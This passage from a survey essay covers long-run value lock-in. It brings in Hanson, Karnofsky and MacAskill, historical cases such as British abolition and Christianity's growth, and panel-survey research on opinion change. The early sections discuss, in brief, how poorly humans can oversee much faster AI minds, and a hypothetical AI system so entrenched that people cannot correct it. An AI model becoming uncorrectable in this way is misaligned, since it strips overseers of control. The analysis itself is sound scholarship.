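The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. In the backup example, a danger that shrank as 1/*t*² left a good chance of lasting for ever. The same would be true here if an AI became better at checking itself quickly enough, but nobody knows whether one would. It would be safer for an institution to stop rewriting its AI, because weaker minds would then never have to judge stronger ones. But this would work only if the institution had no serious rivals, because competitors that kept improving their AI would overtake it.

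Keeping a human in charge of major decisions, which might seem a simpler safeguard, could preserve that person's values perfectly yet give them almost no influence over what happens. Tomasik points out that voters already struggle to understand the policies they vote on, and a person asked to approve the plans of a galaxy full of much faster minds would struggle far more.

### Rivals on Earth and beyond

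Hanson made a more general objection in 2022, when he reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that the values of firms, cities and nations change a great deal even though these institutions can last indefinitely, and that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age. He doubts that designers will be able to keep an AI's values in a separate, protected part of its code. He also doubts that any one AI will improve quickly enough to take over the world.

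The examples are weaker evidence against the full proposal than against immortality alone. No company can restore its founders to their original state to settle a board disagreement. Software rots largely because the systems around it change, and a powerful enough institution could slow or prevent those changes. Hanson's doubts about a takeover are harder to answer, because many of the safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be too slow or resource-intensive for an institution with strong competitors.

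Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this may be the most important century in history, also singles out competition in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He thinks advanced technology could remove most sources of instability, including ageing, changes in population, natural disasters and the difficulty of monitoring a large society, but he sees less reason to expect it to end attacks from outside. War might still die out if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of a several-century lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easy to defend.

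Karnofsky therefore distinguishes three long-run futures. Governments might lock in whatever they choose. Competition might lead to a predictable version of Assadi's evolutionary future, with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings filling the galaxy. Or the future might stay open, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two. He says he is "far from confident" in this reasoning and considers lock-in one of the less developed parts of his case.

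Even a power that ruled Earth completely might one day meet aliens. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't think any lock-in of values would last forever. Finnveden and colleagues largely agree that aliens are the most likely threat to an otherwise permanent order, since they could be stronger than us when we first met. But they cite a model in which we probably won't see aliens for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. If that is right, aliens would threaten the longest forms of lock-in, but values could still be locked in for several million years before we met them.

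### Who would want it

Many groups might want some values to last without wanting to freeze everything. Libertarians might want a permanent ban on interfering with personal freedom, and almost everyone might want to prevent the use of weapons that could end civilisation. MacAskill adds that leaving the future open can seem reckless. A democrat might not want to risk a fascist takeover centuries from now, and a fascist would have the same worry about democracy.

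Rulers might also seek more stability than they first intended, out of fear. If AI sped up politics and war as much as thought, a human leader might live through centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years. Leaders might build surveillance systems and automated armies just to survive it. Once they had paid for these, Finnveden and colleagues suggest, making their rule last much longer might cost little extra. In so rich a world, reaching agreement would probably be a bigger obstacle than money, although rival powers might jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise.

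Fixing values permanently could be a disaster even if the people who chose them meant well. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, people can never specify everything they value, so any fixed set of goals will leave out things that later generations recognise as important. The paper's example is an AI system from 2026 that takes too little account of digital minds that can suffer. By 2050 people might realise the mistake but find the system too entrenched to change.

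One response is to protect people's ability to change their minds without deciding in advance what they should conclude. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its members endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, MacAskill says that if lock-in is unavoidable, the values that last should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". He would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but he thinks a completely hands-off approach would let the most militarily powerful ideologies suppress the rest. People would therefore have to lock in some institutions to prevent a broader lock-in, which he calls "the lock-in paradox".

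Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of this remedy, because a power able to limit competition could also impose its own values. Carlsmith had the same fear about policing locusts. Dividing the power among several independent bodies might help, as Adams believed it would in a republic, but each body would need some way to stop the others from taking over.

Even a well-protected debate needs rules about who may take part. If the founders gave votes only to biological humans, digital minds could argue for the right to vote but would depend on humans to grant it. Giving every digital mind a vote would let a digital candidate win by making a million copies of himself to vote for him.

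## Historical cases of values that spread, lasted or were suppressed

People have long tried to spread values or wipe them out, using schools, petitions, warships and executions, and historians can trace some of these attempts over centuries. No government has yet used stored copies of its founders and loyal machines to do this. A movement that wins by luck, or by turning into something its founders would have hated, has had influence without much control. To judge how much control people had, we need to know what spread their values, how easily events could have gone differently, and whether the early holders would have liked the result.

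### Why Britain gave up the slave trade

For most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade at all usually believed it could not be changed, according to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023). In 1787, a small group of activists in London founded a society to abolish the trade. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to free more than 800,000 slaves in the empire. It paid the slaveowners £20 million, about 5% of GDP according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

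The historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, thought economics explained most of Britain's abolition of the slave trade. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that Britain's Caribbean colonies had been declining since American independence and were growing more sugar than their protected market could absorb. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition," he wrote, in a passage that the historian David Brion Davis quotes in The New York Review of Books. If Williams was right, abolition is poor evidence that values have power, because economic self-interest explains most of it.

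The trade figures count against him. Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued that Britain had destroyed a business that was still thriving. British trade with the West Indies grew sharply between the early 1780s and the end of the century. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that it peaked at 21% of British overseas trade in 1803–07, just as Parliament was voting for abolition. At that time, British ships carried about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. By 1850 the colonies' share of sugar production had fallen to 15%.

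Williams still has defenders. In a 2012 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Barbara Solow cited David Ryden's finding that London's warehouses were full of unsaleable sugar and that the planters were begging Parliament for subsidies. Davis replied that the slump Ryden described covered only the late 1790s to 1807, and that Ryden often ignored how the war with Napoleon had affected exports. A short glut might have made abolition easier to pass, but it is a weak explanation for why the ban was permanent.

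A milder version of Williams's thesis holds up better. Wright (2020), in *Slavery and Anglo-American capitalism revisited*, argues that slavery was once vital to the growth of British industry and commerce, but that they no longer needed it by the nineteenth century. This is compatible with Drescher's figures, since a trade can be profitable without being essential to the country. Wright's argument helps explain how Britain could afford to give up slavery, but not why it wanted to.

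### What the campaign cost

For sixty years after 1807, Britain tried to stop other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that giving up slavery and suppressing the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year, although the items they list add up to 1.95%. Patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points of this, and the payment to slaveowners for 0.09. About three-quarters of the total is business that Britain gave up, including the slave trade itself, exports to Africa and the Caribbean, and the shipping of sugar. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much that business would have been worth. Government spending on the campaign was a smaller share of national income than the untied foreign aid that rich countries gave between 1975 and 1996, which averaged 0.23%.

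Besides spending money, Britain lost about 5,000 people in its campaign against the slave trade, mostly to disease off West Africa. Its searches of foreign ships also caused serious quarrels with France and the United States.

Britain had one possible selfish motive, which was to deny slaves to its competitors once it had stopped buying them itself. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that this mattered much. By the late 1830s, when Britain began pressing other countries hard, a shortage of slaves abroad mainly made sugar more expensive in Britain. Almost no Britons stood to gain except the West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence.

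For decades, Britain's campaign against the slave trade achieved little. Its patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but traders landed around 2.25 million Africans in the Americas between 1811 and 1860. The historian David Eltis estimates that they would have landed about 290,000 more without British pressure, which means Britain prevented roughly 11% of the traffic. The large change came when Brazil, by then the biggest buyer, enforced a ban in 1850. British warships had been seizing Brazilian slave ships under an 1845 act, and Kaufmann and Pape describe a short war between the two countries in 1850.

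Belief was a major reason for Britain's persistence. Marginal Revolution reports that the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology was the dominant factor in support for keeping them. Kaufmann and Pape trace the belief to Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one of several national sins for which God would punish the country. The three largest of these groups made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% in the mid-1830s. They succeeded partly because the main parties were so evenly matched that a well-organised minority could sometimes decide who governed.

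Drescher gives more credit to ordinary people. Almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833, and signatures in favour outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one. But there were limits to what the public would pay to oppose slavery. In 1846 Parliament began to equalise the duties on sugar, which let cheap slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil into Britain. British credit and manufactured goods also helped to finance the illegal slave trade while the navy was chasing slave ships.

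### Whether abolition could have failed

Christopher Leslie Brown, a Columbia University historian who wrote *Moral Capital* (2006), makes the strongest case that British abolition was not inevitable. He starts from the fact that many Britons in the mid-eighteenth century thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown explains that almost everyone with power in the empire benefited from saying nothing until the American Revolution made slavery a political weapon. American patriots then blamed British slave merchants, and the British blamed American planters.

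Brown has stated this conclusion more strongly in some interviews than in others. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth. In the Asterisk interview, he said only that today's worldwide ban on slavery was not inevitable, and he explicitly declined to call it unlikely. He does think slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

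Antislavery took off in the same country and the same decades as the Industrial Revolution, which would be a strange coincidence if the two were unrelated. Brown admits that historians haven't settled how they were linked. He is much more dismissive of the idea that people become kinder as they get richer and better educated, because the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, as was Rome. He also doesn't think machines would have made slaves useless, since owners wanted them for sex, household service, soldiering and displaying status too.

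These replies show that wealth alone doesn't end slavery. They are less effective against a theory that combines wealth with mass literacy and a wider franchise, which neither Rome nor Europe in 1750 had. Brown sketches a similar theory in the 80,000 Hours interview, though he says he doesn't really believe it. According to this theory, more democratic politics brought in middle-class people who were rich enough to take part but not to own slaves, and who resented slave owners' privileges. Asked later for the least bad argument that abolition was inevitable, Brown suggests that the American Revolution might have made it so, but he doesn't hold that view either.

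### MacAskill's lesson and his critics

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses Brown's research to argue that abolition is evidence that moral change depends on what people choose to do. He calls the late eighteenth century "a moment of plasticity", when values could have developed in several ways, and he thinks we may be living in another. He especially admires Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who used guerrilla theatre to shame slaveowners in the early eighteenth century.

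Wyman-McCarthy notices that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses what the activists chose to do with it. This difference matters when judging how much control anyone had. The abolitionists made good use of the American Revolution, but they didn't cause it, and the same people with the same convictions might have achieved very little thirty years earlier.

Several critics think MacAskill leaves out most of the politics of abolition. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that the book barely covers the Haitian revolution, in which slaves overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas, and that he can't recall it mentioning the American Civil War. He thinks MacAskill credits moral change with results that came from revolution, war and buying off slaveowners. *What We Owe the Past*, an article in the journal Logos,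 finds a "strangely naive understanding of history" in the book. The historian Robin Blackburn, writing in New Left Review, links the timing of the 1807 act to events that had little to do with Quakers. Victory at Trafalgar had secured Britain's control of the seas, and Parliament knew that the United States would probably ban slave imports the following year and didn't want the Americans to take the moral credit.

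MacAskill acknowledged that he was telling only part of the story. He set slave resistance aside because its causes are easy to understand, whereas it is surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. That is a reasonable way to choose what to explain, but it makes drawing a lesson for reformers riskier, because the reformers' efforts may have worked only in combination with the wars and revolts he left out.

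Asterisk's review of *What We Owe The Future* argues that abolition is hard to claim as an achievement for the very long run, even on MacAskill's own terms. If slavery would otherwise have ended a century later, the abolitionists spared millions of people, but the world of the year one million might be much the same either way. To change that world, they would have had to prevent slavery from becoming permanent or start a chain of further changes that would never have happened without them. Brown sees such a chain in the campaign for women's rights, which he thinks drew directly on antislavery, although he expects that some movement for women's equality would have arisen anyway.

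The abolitionists got only part of what they wanted. Most of them expected slavery to die out once the trade had stopped, and when it didn't, they started a second campaign. Nearly all assumed that freed people would keep working on the plantations, but many refused, so planters brought in indentured labourers from Asia and Africa. Later in the century, European governments used the suppression of slavery as an excuse to colonise Africa, and in the twentieth century some governments built enormous new systems of forced labour. Still, slavery is now illegal everywhere and the people who practise it have to hide it, which the abolitionists of 1787 would surely have counted as a victory.

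### Confucianism under the Qin and the Han

Confucius (551–479 BC) wanted rulers to govern by virtue and ritual more than by punishment, but he had little success persuading them. His followers were one of several competing schools when the state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC and united China. Its king took the title of First Emperor and, according to the historian Sima Qian, expected his successors to number themselves down to the ten-thousandth generation. In 213 BC he ordered people to burn privately owned copies of the Odes, the Documents and the writings of the philosophical schools. Sima Qian also says that the emperor had more than 460 scholars killed the following year. Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that had replaced the Qin, and modern historians doubt parts of his account.

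The suppression failed largely because the Qin dynasty collapsed after 15 years. Many people who had memorised the texts were still alive, and some had hidden copies. According to tradition, an old scholar named Fu Sheng walled up the Documents in his house and taught from what was left after the wars. If the ban had lasted 80 years, nobody who had studied the books before it would have been alive to teach them.

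The Mohists taught that people should care impartially for everyone. The philosopher Han Fei named them and the Confucians as the leading schools of his day, but Mohism faded away around the time of the Qin and early Han dynasties, and nobody is sure why. The Qin banned both schools' books, so the ban can't by itself explain why only Confucianism recovered.

Confucianism later spread because the state rewarded people for learning it. In 136 BC Emperor Wu of the Han created official posts for specialists in five classics that Confucians revered, and in 124 BC he gave them an academy with 50 students. Graduates could become officials, so ambitious families had a reason to study the classics whether or not they admired Confucius. But the Confucians' success may also have depended on an accident. *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (Liang Cai, 2014) argues that they were still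 a small minority among Emperor Wu's high officials, and that they rose afterwards because witchcraft trials at the end of his reign had destroyed the families who stood in their way.

Confucius might have had trouble recognising parts of later Confucianism. The *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, reports that he did not discuss prodigies or spirits, yet the Han scholar Dong Zhongshu taught that floods and eclipses were Heaven's warnings to the ruler. The Han also kept much of the Qin's harsh penal law. In the twelfth century Zhu Xi reinterpreted the tradition using a metaphysics partly influenced by Buddhism. With some interruptions, his commentaries were the standard for the civil service examinations from 1313 until the examinations were abolished in 1905. In 1394 the first Ming emperor had 85 passages cut from the *Mencius*, the school's second great book, because they put the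 people's interests above the ruler's. The full text returned within a few decades.

Confucius cared deeply about respect for parents, mourning rites and the study of old books, and all three lasted. His hope that virtue would restrain rulers fared much worse. Emperors chose which of his teachings to reward, and they had little reason to reward this one.

### How Christianity grew

The Han case suggests that a creed needs a powerful sponsor, but Christianity grew for almost three centuries without one. The sociologist Rodney Stark (1996), in *The Rise of Christianity*, argued that it needed no miracles or mass conversions either. He supposed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade, slightly slower than the Mormon church's average in its first century. After 31 decades, in the year 350, there would have been

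1,000 × 1.4³¹ ≈ 33.9 million,

or a little over half of the Roman Empire's roughly 60 million people.

On this model, there would have been very few Christians for a long time. They would have numbered about 7,500 in the year 100 and 218,000 in 200, which is less than 0.4% of the population, and would have reached 6.3 million only in 300. Stark thought that most converts joined because their friends or relatives already had. He also thought that Christians survived more often because they nursed one another through epidemics, and had more children because they rejected abortion and the killing of unwanted infants. If he was right, Christianity grew partly through selection, because its practices helped Christians to outnumber their neighbours.

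Stark's calculation shows that steady growth could have been enough, but not that it happened. No Roman official counted the Christians, so the starting figure is a guess, and Stark chose the rate partly because it produces a plausible total. Small changes to the rate greatly change the result. At 30% a decade there would have been only 3.4 million Christians in 350, and at 50% there would have been 288 million, several times the population of the empire. In *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018), Bart Ehrman thinks growth was probably faster at the beginning and slower later.

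The model is also least informative about the most important period, the decades after the emperor Constantine took up Christianity in 312 and gave the Church money, buildings and legal privileges. On Stark's figures, the number of Christians grew from 8.8 million in 310 to 34 million in 350, so about three-quarters of the final total came from those four decades. Stark thought Constantine backed a movement that was already winning. But Christianity could also have reached 34 million by 350 if it had stalled at a tenth of the population and then grown because emperors favoured it, in which case it would have owed its success to Constantine's conversion.

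Christianity changed as it gained followers, and sometimes the changes made that growth possible. The first Christians were Jews who disagreed about whether converts had to be circumcised and keep the dietary laws. Paul argued that they didn't, and dropping these requirements made it much easier for non-Jews to join. The groups that kept the law dwindled and eventually disappeared. A Christian who thought the law essential would have seen the religion come to dominate the Roman Empire by abandoning something he considered central to it.

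Christianity changed further when it gained political power. Around 212 the Christian writer Tertullian told a Roman governor that nobody should force others to practise a religion. Two centuries later Augustine, a bishop in the same part of North Africa, defended the use of state force to bring Christian dissenters back into the Church, and bishops were asking soldiers to enforce doctrine. Augustine's arguments might have persuaded Tertullian, but Christians found them persuasive only once they controlled the state. Belief in one God and in the resurrection of Jesus lasted throughout, as did baptism and charity to the poor, so a first-century Christian would still have approved of much in the fifth-century Church.

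### The Cathars and the Waldensians

In 1209 the Church used that kind of force on a much larger scale. Many people in Languedoc, in what is now southern France, revered holy men and women whom later writers called Cathars. Inquisitors reported that these holy people believed an evil power had made the material world, and that their only sacrament was the laying on of hands. After someone murdered a papal envoy in 1208, Pope Innocent III called a crusade against them and the nobles who tolerated them. The crusaders sacked Béziers the next year, and the pope's representatives claimed almost 20,000 people were killed, probably an exaggeration.

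Twenty years of war removed the Cathars' protectors but left many believers alive. Inquisitors then pursued them more slowly, by tracing their contacts. In 1245 and 1246, two inquisitors questioned more than 5,000 people around Toulouse and wrote down who had met whom. The Cathars were vulnerable to this method because only someone who had received their sacrament could pass it on. In 1321, the authorities burned Guillaume Bélibaste, the last such person known in Languedoc, 112 years after the war began.

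The Church's suppression of the Cathars seems to have been a complete success, although historians disagree about what it destroyed. Mark Gregory Pegg argues in *A Most Holy War* (2008) that there was never an organised Cathar church, and that inquisitors mistook a local custom of honouring "good men" for an international heresy. Other historians think there is good evidence that the Cathars had shared doctrines and bishops. If Pegg is right, the Church wiped out a way of life, but partly invented the creed it claimed to have defeated.

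The same Church failed to suppress the Waldensians. They began in the 1170s as followers of Valdes, a merchant of Lyon who gave away his wealth and preached without permission. A papal decree of 1184 condemned them together with the Cathars, and inquisitors hunted them for centuries. They survived in the Alpine valleys west of Turin, where villages were hard to reach and even harder to control. The mountains partly protected them, as the sea did Assadi's Andaman islanders. Italy still has a Waldensian church.

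Yet the Waldensians of 1500 might not have approved of the church that now bears their name. In 1532 their leaders joined the Protestant Reformation, which gave them powerful allies. To fit in with these allies, a community that had survived persecution gave up many of the values and practices that had set it apart, including its wandering, unmarried preachers and its refusal to swear oaths.

### What cases can show

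Britain's campaign proves that a state can pay heavily for a moral cause for sixty years, and Bélibaste's death shows that persecution can work, but neither shows how often such things happen. Kaufmann and Pape say they chose the British campaign because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, and that they found no other case that clearly met their definition.

Values that survived also get most of the attention. Suppose 1,000 sects each had a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. About ten would last, and anyone who studied those ten would notice their devoted founders, sacred books and memorable rituals. The other 990 may have had all of these too. Few people today could name a Mohist, and what we know about the Cathars comes largely from their persecutors. Collecting more famous cases wouldn't correct this bias.

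Historians can't rerun history without a suspected cause, so they usually compare countries instead. Drescher found that French antislavery never combined stable leaders with a mass following, and Brown thinks that Portugal, France and the Netherlands would probably not have developed movements to end their own slave trades without British pressure. This is evidence that commerce and Enlightenment ideas weren't enough by themselves to produce such movements. But these countries were not independent cases, because Britain acted early and then pressured the others. For example, a Dutch movement that might otherwise have arisen in 1840 would have had no Dutch slave trade left to abolish.

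It is even harder to judge how much depended on particular people. Brown considers Thomas Clarkson, who helped found the London society in his twenties, the most important person in the English movement. He says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one, and that there's "no way to know" how events would have turned out.

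## Surveys of how values change within and between generations

Historians learn most about values that somebody fought over or wrote down. Since the 1970s, pollsters have asked random samples of ordinary people the same questions every few years, which avoids the bias towards famous survivors. The record covers only about five decades, but it can help show whether a society's values change because people change their minds or because different people take their place, which is hard to settle from the historical cases.

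### Changed minds and changed populations

Suppose a country has three equally large generations, and 80% of the oldest, 60% of the middle one and 40% of the youngest support a certain law. Overall support is 60%. Twenty years later the oldest generation has died and a new one has grown up, only 20% of which supports the law. Overall support is now 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Demographers call this cohort replacement, a cohort being a group of people born around the same time. If support had also fallen by six points in each surviving generation, overall support would be 36%. Replacement would then account for 20 points of the 24-point fall, and people changing their minds for the other four.

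In *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, Keskintürk (2026) does this calculation with real data from the General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of American adults running since 1972. The share who favoured laws against interracial marriage fell from about 37% in the early 1970s to 16% in the early 1990s. His figures for each five-year step add up to about 11 points from replacement and nine from changes within cohorts.

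Generational replacement can also account for nearly all of a change in values. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*. Support was 55% among people born before 1928 and 25% among those aged 26 or younger. By 2019, support had fallen to a quarter of Americans, but views within each of these cohorts had barely changed.

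*America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout 2022) compared 283 General Social Survey measures of attitudes, behaviour and identity between 1972 and 2018. For 69% of them, differences between cohorts were larger than changes over time within cohorts. Of the 224 that measured opinions or attitudes, 62% were more liberal in the youngest cohorts than in the oldest, and 5% were more conservative. Within cohorts, 51% became more liberal and 11% more conservative, so people changing their minds usually added to the effect of younger cohorts replacing older ones. Views on abortion changed very little, ranking 237th out of 283 for total change.

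How much values change because people change their minds, and how much because younger generations replace older ones, varies with the subject and the period. In Gallup polls of Americans between 2000 and 2024, shifts across the whole population accounted for much of the change in social and political attitudes, and differences between cohorts accounted for rather little. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, a study of 56 questions in eight countries, found that replacement mattered more for sensitive issues. A plausible reason is that people seldom hear arguments about things they avoid discussing.

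People can keep their values for life and still lose control of their society as younger generations replace them. Most of the older Americans who wanted to ban communist books apparently never changed their minds. As with Tomasik's medieval peasants, this doesn't establish that the change was value drift, but it does suggest that anyone who wants to influence the next century's values should pay more attention to the young than to their parents. It also supports MacAskill's worry about immortality, since a population that stopped dying would lose one of the main ways its opinions have changed.

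### How settled adults are

Researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly, in a panel study, to find out whether individuals change. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used GSS panels from between 2006 and 2014, in which each person was interviewed three times over four years. It tested two models against 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour. In the "active updating" model, people revise their views and the revision lasts. In the "settled dispositions" model, each person has a fixed baseline, and any departure from it is a passing mood or a mistake in answering.

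A third interview can distinguish the models. Suppose someone says yes in the first interview and no in the second. If she has really changed her mind, she will probably say no again. If her baseline is fixed, her third answer is equally likely to match either of the first two. Kiley and Vaisey express this as

E(*y*₃) = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁,

where *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the three answers, α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers are equally informative and there is no sign of lasting change. As φ approaches 1, only the more recent answer matters.

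One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had answered at random in the third interview, about 129 would have repeated their second answer, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is slightly too low, because the 129 already include some people whose change was lasting. If everyone with a lasting change repeated their second answer and half of the others did so by chance, about 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample, had a lasting change.

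About 40% of the measures showed no lasting change, including many on race, gender, abortion and civil liberties. On most of the rest, lasting change affected less than 1% of people, and never more than 5%. On a few questions, such as whether other people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

The exceptions tended to involve public events or habits that other people reinforce. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, during a period when leading politicians were changing their positions. People who started going to church or to bars often kept going. Confidence in the executive branch changed the most, but largely because the country elected a new president between two of the interviews.

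Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that their method can't detect a change in which everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs the movement and φ doesn't register it. This matters for their conclusion that recent changes in opinion about marijuana came mainly from cohort replacement. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025) reports that support for legalisation rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in less than ten years. Replacement alone is too slow to explain that rise. In a decade, the United States gains about 19 new adults for every 100 it started with and loses about 11 to death. Even if all the new adults had favoured legalisation and all the dead had opposed it, support would have reached only about 50%, so many people must have changed their minds.

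Small rates of lasting change also add up. If a net 0.5% of a cohort moved to one side of an issue every two years, its opinion would shift by more than 11 percentage points over the 46 years that Hout studied.

Later studies mostly report changes of similar size, even where they use different terms for them. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed each GSS panel separately with a different statistical method, giving 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, with the rest unclear. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three measures: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring about the method, because a gun usually stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

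Longer panels show more change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) tested 428 measures from five countries, including some measures that tracked people for decades. For 297 of them, the best-fitting model let each person move steadily in some direction. But the average movement was only about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a person who started at the median and kept moving upward for 50 years would reach about the 64th percentile. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) also found significant change in the attitudes of cohorts aged over 60, contrary to the stereotype that older people's views are fixed.

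Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, tried to settle the dispute by measuring how much of the difference between people comes from change. They took 609 measures from seven panels and set aside random fluctuation. Changes during the panel accounted for about 9% of the remaining variation in the median measure, and at most 26% in any measure. Differences that people already had when the panel began accounted for the rest. Those differences need not all come from childhood, since someone who joins a panel at 50 has already had three decades of adult experience. Americans with college degrees showed less lasting change than those without them on more than 80% of the GSS measures, so higher education may do more to settle people's opinions than to open them to change.

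None of these methods can easily identify who changed. Suppose average support for a policy rises by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone may have moved by 0.1, or a tenth of people may have switched completely, or 55% may have switched towards the policy while 45% switched away from it. Keskintürk and colleagues found that panel data can rule out some such explanations, but very different ones often fit equally well. The difference would matter to anyone trying to steer values, because the same average change could mean that a campaign had shifted a whole country slightly or converted a small group.

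### Whether countries are growing more alike

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who led it for many years, expected people's priorities to change as their countries became richer and life more secure. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, tested this with data from 65 societies. They placed each society on two scales: one from traditional values, such as deference to religion and parental authority, to secular ones, and another from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on tolerance, trust and self-expression.

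Richer societies generally scored higher on both scales, as Inglehart had expected. But societies with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still differed from one another after Inglehart and Baker accounted for wealth. Churches didn't seem to maintain these differences directly, because German Catholics had more in common with German Protestants than with Catholics abroad. Inglehart and Baker thought that religious traditions had shaped national institutions, which then passed values on to everyone. The changes could also reverse, as when Russians, for example, put more emphasis on security after their economy collapsed in the 1990s.

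Two decades later, Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries had been growing further apart. They analysed 40 questions that 406,185 people in 76 countries answered between 1981 and 2022. The values that diverged most were:

- how far people could justify homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion (six separate questions)
- how important it was for children to learn obedience.

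People in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more permissive on these questions, while views elsewhere stayed fairly stable. The gap widened most between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. According to Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift*, views diverged mainly on values that set individual freedom against obedience to the group, and the divergence was unrelated to how religious or secular a value was.

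Wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. Countries with similar incomes tended to hold similar values throughout the four decades, but being neighbours became a steadily better predictor of similar values. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a summary from the paper's publisher, compares Canada with Hong Kong. Income per person grew by a similar amount in both places between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Teaching children to work hard also became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong.

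Countries' values can diverge in this sense even when they move in the same direction. If acceptance of divorce rose from 30% to 70% in one country and from 20% to 35% in another, the gap would grow from 10 to 35 percentage points. The second country might or might not catch up later. The findings therefore count against the idea that growing wealth will soon give everyone the same values, but they are weak evidence about where societies would end up after centuries of moral reflection.

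Translation is another difficulty, since no two languages have words for "justifiable" or "obedience" that mean quite the same thing. A translation that is slightly wrong in every survey would distort a country's level more than its trend, so it is a bigger problem for comparing countries at one moment than for measuring divergence. Changes in what people feel able to tell an interviewer could also distort the trend. Where homosexuality is a crime, some people who privately accept it will say they don't. If candour had increased only in the West, stated values would have diverged more than private ones. The World Values Survey's eighth wave, dated 2024–2026, should extend the comparison by a few years but won't remove this problem.

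### Whether better arguments win

Opinion can move through replacement or persuasion, but neither explains why it usually moves in a particular direction. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues think the direction depends on the kinds of moral argument available to each side. They start from research suggesting that liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm and fairness, whereas conservatives also respond to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. Arguments about harm can therefore persuade almost anyone, unlike arguments about purity, which persuade mainly conservatives.

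In a simplified version, half the population is liberal and half conservative. One side of an issue has only arguments from fairness, and the other has only arguments from purity. Each year a few people hear an argument for the side they don't hold. Liberals can move only towards the fairness side, so eventually all of them hold it. Conservatives can move either way, so if they find both arguments equally persuasive, they end up evenly split, and the fairness side has 75% support overall. If that side began with little support, it gains support in both groups, but faster among liberals.

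The researchers asked people which kinds of argument applied to each position, then compared the answers with 44 years of American polling. The more that arguments about harm and fairness favored a position over its opposite, the faster it gained support. This fits how quickly opinion changed on gay rights and how little it changed on abortion, where both sides can appeal to harm. In later studies in the United States, Britain, Brazil and Israel, groups such as liberals and conservatives rated the arguments almost identically, so the ratings don't simply reflect which side the raters were on.

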